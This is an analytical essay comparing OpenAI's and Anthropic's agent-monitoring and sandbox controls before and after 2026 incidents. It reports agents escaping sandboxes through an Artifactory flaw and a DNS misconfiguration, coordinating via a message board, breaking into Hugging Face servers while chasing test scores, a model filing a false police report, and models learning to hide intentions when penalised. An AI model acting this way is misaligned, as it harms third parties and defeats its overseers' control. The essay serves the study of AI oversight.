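| Who hears, and how fast | People, for suspicious cases | Security and training teams, usually within 15 minutes for the gravest alerts | Researchers, who read about 50 transcripts a week | Human reviewers, with delays |

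Reinforcement learning is training in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success. GPT-6 Astra is OpenAI's flagship model.

Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) describes the October system. Classifiers called probes, which take little compute, check the model's internal activity for worrying patterns. A reviewer model then reads the recent conversation, the reasoning and the tool calls. If it finds something, an investigating agent reconstructs the case from the full history and can run code to check details. For sensitive work, another automated step compares the transcript with network records before deciding whether to alert a person. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* adds that frontier training and internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, go straight to the reviewer model.

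At OpenAI, only alerts from frontier training can wake someone at night. Other alerts go out during office hours, and OpenAI has switched them off for internal Codex traffic because of false alarms. A model still reads all of that traffic, but nobody gets an urgent message about what it finds. A framework that listed "monitoring of internal agents" as a commitment would be accurate for both frontier training and internal Codex traffic, despite this difference in alerts.

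The two companies' controls share one number, a 5% sampling rate. OpenAI doesn't yet know whether its probes recognise unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, so it also passes on a random 5% of the activity they clear. Anthropic used a 5% sample in April. The match could come from copying, but 5% is a popular choice. If a third of engineers would pick it anyway and a copier would keep it nine times in ten, the match is less than three times as likely with copying as without it. The samples also have different purposes, since OpenAI is checking for what another filter missed and Anthropic is covering software that it watches less closely.

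A more interesting similarity is that neither company punishes a model when these monitors catch it. When a training example sets off OpenAI's monitors, the company neither lowers the model's reward nor removes the example. Anthropic doesn't train its models against its monitor for cheating in training data. An outsider might expect the opposite, because punishing the model seems an obvious use of a monitor.

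An early OpenAI result gives companies that accept it a technical reason to keep monitors out of the reward. *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that when researchers penalised a model for "bad thoughts" in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting, most of the misbehaviour continued and the model learned to hide its intentions. A company that had never seen this result might well have trained against its monitor, so the shared practice probably comes partly from a common source and partly from the problem itself.

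Outside reviewers who tested monitoring at OpenAI and Anthropic found gaps in coverage at both.

### The break-ins of July 2026

OpenAI's trouble began in May, during training, when some agents couldn't complete their tasks because they needed files that they had no way to fetch. One left a note on Artifactory asking whether any other agent had the file. Other agents found the note and began using the service as a message board. On 26 May, agents used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concedes that an internal team noticed both the messages and the internet access in late May, but that the people who later led the response didn't know about the board or grasp its significance.

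On 27 June a security tool flagged unusual activity, and on-call staff advised that the evaluation could continue. The agents' heavy use crashed Artifactory on 4 July. OpenAI repaired it, blocked the flaw that had given agents administrator access, and restarted its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July. By the next day agents had found another way onto the internet. They were working on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can find and exploit software flaws, and they looked elsewhere for the answers. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

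Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, eight days after the break-in started, and the company announced its involvement on 21 July. The agents had been running without the safeguards that OpenAI puts on its products, because a filter that blocks a model's attempts would spoil a test of the most it can do. OpenAI's monitors for misaligned behaviour were also inactive in these evaluations, although that reason doesn't apply to a monitor that doesn't block anything.

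Anthropic reported its three incidents on 30 July. Its models, also running without cyber safeguards, gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests at an outside company. The testers had told Claude that it had no internet access, but someone had left the connection open by mistake. The models came across signs that the systems were real, but may have explained them away and kept believing they were in a simulation. In one case the invented target had the same name as a real website.

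OpenAI's agents got past a barrier, while Anthropic's models used access that nothing blocked. In both companies' incidents, the models single-mindedly pursued a narrow test score. OpenAI found that its models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and that these accounted for 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board.

Anthropic has some experimental evidence that this tendency comes from training. It trained a model on 80 of its real training environments in which models had cheated or could have cheated. In simulations based partly on the Hugging Face incident, that model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less. Another language model wrote every tool response, so the experiment can't establish how the trained model would act on real systems. It does suggest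 that any developer that trains on flawed tasks can run into the same problem, which is necessary for companies to arrive at similar controls independently.

Meta and Google also had incidents, both involving the testing contractor Irregular, which ITPro also linked to incidents at Anthropic and OpenAI. The Hugging Face breach started in OpenAI's own research systems, so a contractor's settings don't explain it, but one supplier's mistakes may explain the others. Incidents at four companies are therefore weaker evidence of a universal problem than they appear, because they may not be independent cases. Galton raised the same objection about neighbouring cultures.

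A contractor that several companies share can spread fixes as easily as mistakes. If it rebuilds its test environment to satisfy one customer, it has little reason to keep a weaker version for the others.

### Controls before and after

The table separates what the two companies had before the July incidents from what they introduced afterwards.

| Company and control | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
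| OpenAI, network isolation | Sandboxes with no internet or limited access, and a shared package service | 20 July: denial of all outbound traffic from research sandboxes at first, and removal of the package service. October: decision to take frontier training off the internet |
| OpenAI, live monitoring | Review of coding agents after sessions; no behaviour monitors in cyber evaluations | August: pages at any hour for the most severe alerts. October: monitors on all frontier training and evaluations |
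| OpenAI, pauses | June: no stop after an alert. Early July: a short stop for repairs | 20 July: block on ExploitGym. 25 July: end of all training and use of the main model involved. August: two-week pause in training Astra |
| Anthropic, network isolation | From April: default block on outbound traffic from its clusters. Outside test sites relied on their own settings | August: stronger isolation for high-risk cyber tests. October: no live internet in internal evaluations |
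| Anthropic, live monitoring | Some high-risk evaluations; usually a sample of transcripts afterwards | August: a classifier that stops escape attempts before they run |
| Anthropic, pauses | April: a freeze of about a month on changes to training environments | By the end of August: a stop and restart of cyber evaluations, and several weeks without higher-risk training |
| Anthropic, outside testers | The set-up of each test environment was the main defence | August: a common set of practices |

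The practices for outside testers apply to organisations that test unreleased Anthropic models with reduced cyber safeguards. The sandbox should have no internet access by default, and testers should check this before every evaluation. Before testing, they should let the model try to escape under close supervision and confirm that each task can be solved. A monitor configured with the permitted targets should end the test if the model goes beyond them.

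Anthropic also wants testers to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as statements of fact, such as "You do not have internet access". If somebody leaves the connection open, the statement becomes false and gives the model a reason to doubt whether anything it sees is real, while the instruction remains clear. This recommendation follows closely from what went wrong in July, and a company that hadn't had such an incident would be unlikely to think of it.

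OpenAI's breach started internally, so the company had less reason to write rules for outsiders. Its later promise to bring evaluators inside the company is about who checks the controls, which is a separate question.

Some of the similarity between the two programmes predates July. Anthropic began its security drive in early April because, it said, its Mythos model was now valuable enough for well-resourced attackers to steal, the usual methods of access control and monitoring no longer suited its agents, and new infrastructure was appearing faster than the security team could cover it. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Most teams had met their targets by early summer, before either company's incidents became public, so the default block on outbound traffic and the cut in standing access can't be responses to them.

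The April freeze on training environments had a separate cause. Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them, and had found that some training runs had accidentally rewarded or penalised the model's chain of thought. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems such as broken tasks or opportunities to cheat.

OpenAI had also started earlier. By March, it had been monitoring coding agents for five months. thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* recounts that the company took a popular internal model offline for further testing before it knew about the Hugging Face incident. In June, Google DeepMind published a plan to treat agents as possible insider threats and use AI models to check their work.

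Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic can have taken the idea for its first monitoring system from the other's 2026 disclosure, because each had a system before the other's disclosure came out. OpenAI's was running by about October 2025, but the public accounts of it appeared in March 2026, and Anthropic's February 2026 report already listed its own. The companies could still have shared ideas through staff or older research, including OpenAI's 2025 paper, which recommended using one model to read another's reasoning. The systems they built differed in the choice of reviewer and in how much it read, as one would expect of two teams working separately from the same published idea.

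### When one company's failure warns another

Anthropic says that OpenAI's disclosure prompted the investigation in which it found its own three incidents. This complicates the simplest account of the changes after July, in which the incidents were a common shock, like the rain in Holzinger and Knill's street of umbrellas. In that account, two companies learned that their agents could attack real systems, and each responded to its own problem.

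This means the timing is not evidence that the companies converged independently. Anthropic's sampling had not found the incidents, and without OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic might have kept testing the same way for months. The companies' decisions to stop evaluations and tighten isolation in the same summer should therefore count as closer to one decision to act than two.

Anthropic's changes don't all have the same origin. Its incidents happened because it relied on one layer of defence, the settings of the test environment. Checking those settings, stating the limits in the prompt and adding a live monitor are direct responses to that weakness. The plan to strengthen the sandbox came from elsewhere, because Anthropic's models had no sandbox to break out of. Anthropic says OpenAI's disclosure made clear that it should harden the sandbox itself. Holzinger and Knill call this lesson-drawing.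 Anthropic learned from OpenAI about a danger it hadn't yet met and then, as far as anyone can tell, built its own defence.

The rule that testers should confirm a task is solvable is harder to classify. Anthropic published it on 31 August, five days after OpenAI's report of 26 August attributed much of its agents' behaviour to unsolvable tasks. The timing suggests borrowing, and Anthropic thanked OpenAI for sharing details of the incident. But Anthropic had also spent part of the spring removing broken tasks from training, so it had reached the same conclusion in a related area before OpenAI published anything. The dates alone can't settle the question, which is the reflection problem again, but an early draft of the rules would.

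The companies' live monitors are the best evidence of separate design. Both companies wanted to catch an escaping agent sooner. Anthropic's classifier stops the agent by itself. OpenAI's system lets the agent continue while other models examine what it did, and alerts a person who can stop the run. If either company had copied the other, their monitors would probably match on the most basic design choice, whether the monitor can stop an agent by itself.

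Shared pressure doesn't explain the earliest measures. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym and cut off outbound traffic on 20 July, the day before it told the public that its agents were responsible, so no regulator or customer had had time to ask for anything. Pressure may well have shaped later measures, as investigations and questions from governments accumulated through the autumn. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which sets out the policy of training frontier models with no live internet access, appeared two days after California sued the company. But OpenAI had already announced that policy in October, so the lawsuit can have affected at most how it was presented.

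The changes also took substantial resources and time, which counts against the idea that they were for show, because a firm that only wanted to reassure its critics could have done less. thezvi quotes Altman as saying that OpenAI had moved "a lot of compute" to alignment research and the new monitoring systems. The company also kept a larger training run on hold while it added safeguards.

### Necessity claimed after the fact

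After a failure, a missing control looks as if it had always been necessary. Companies also have an interest in calling a control an engineering requirement, because that sounds better than saying that a regulator insisted on it or that a rival already had it. If live monitoring of evaluations was plainly required, a sceptic can fairly ask why two of the world's most capable engineering organisations mostly did without it until the summer of 2026.

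The engineering case for automated review predates the 2026 incidents. In March 2025, OpenAI wrote that having people monitor agents by hand "almost certainly won't scale", and gave the example of a person trying to check more than 10,000 lines of complex code. The company had no break-in to explain at the time, and its own session numbers a year later supported the argument.

The other controls have to be tested differently, by looking at what happened where companies faced the problem without them. Anthropic offers something close to a comparison within one company. After July it searched transcripts of its recent internal evaluations. In runs inside its own sandbox tooling, models took advantage of various misconfigurations, but Anthropic found no case of a model breaking through the boundary to outside systems. It found three such cases where an outside test site had left the internet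 open. The two settings differed in other ways, and Anthropic hasn't published how many runs each involved, so the comparison supports network isolation but doesn't show how much it helps.

Isolation alone wasn't enough at OpenAI. On 9 July its outbound controls blocked an agent's attempt to reach the internet, but the agent got out through Artifactory instead. In September, after OpenAI had rebuilt its defences, a model in training found a fault in the settings for DNS (the system that translates internet names into addresses) and used it to reach the internet. This time, Business Today reports, the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later.

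The September escape is better evidence for fast monitoring than OpenAI's own simulation, because it was new to the monitors. In the simulation, OpenAI replayed the July activity through its new monitors, which alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But OpenAI had already used what it learned from the July incident to improve its monitoring methods, and nobody outside the company has published a check of the replay.

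Slow review has also failed. According to Diario TI, one of Anthropic's models sent a false report to the Philadelphia police on 18 July, and the company did not discover it until 28 September, 72 days later. A monitor that reads everything might have missed the report too, but review that late could not have stopped it.

A missing control doesn't always lead to harm. In at least one case, when Anthropic's bioweapon filters were off for contractors for eleven months, the company found no clearly concerning misuse. The public record exaggerates how often missing controls lead to harm. A company that lacks a control has no incident to disclose if it hasn't had one or hasn't noticed one. Researchers would need to know about such companies to say how much any of these controls reduces the risk.

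The Hugging Face timeline allows a rough estimate of how fast a monitor has to be. The agents first extracted secrets from one of the company's servers at 04:38 on 11 July and first ran commands on one at 16:07, about eleven and a half hours later. An alert that reached a person in 18 minutes, as in September, would have left plenty of time to stop them, and OpenAI's system sends such alerts without blocking any action itself. An alert that waited for office hours might have come too late, since 11 July was a Saturday.
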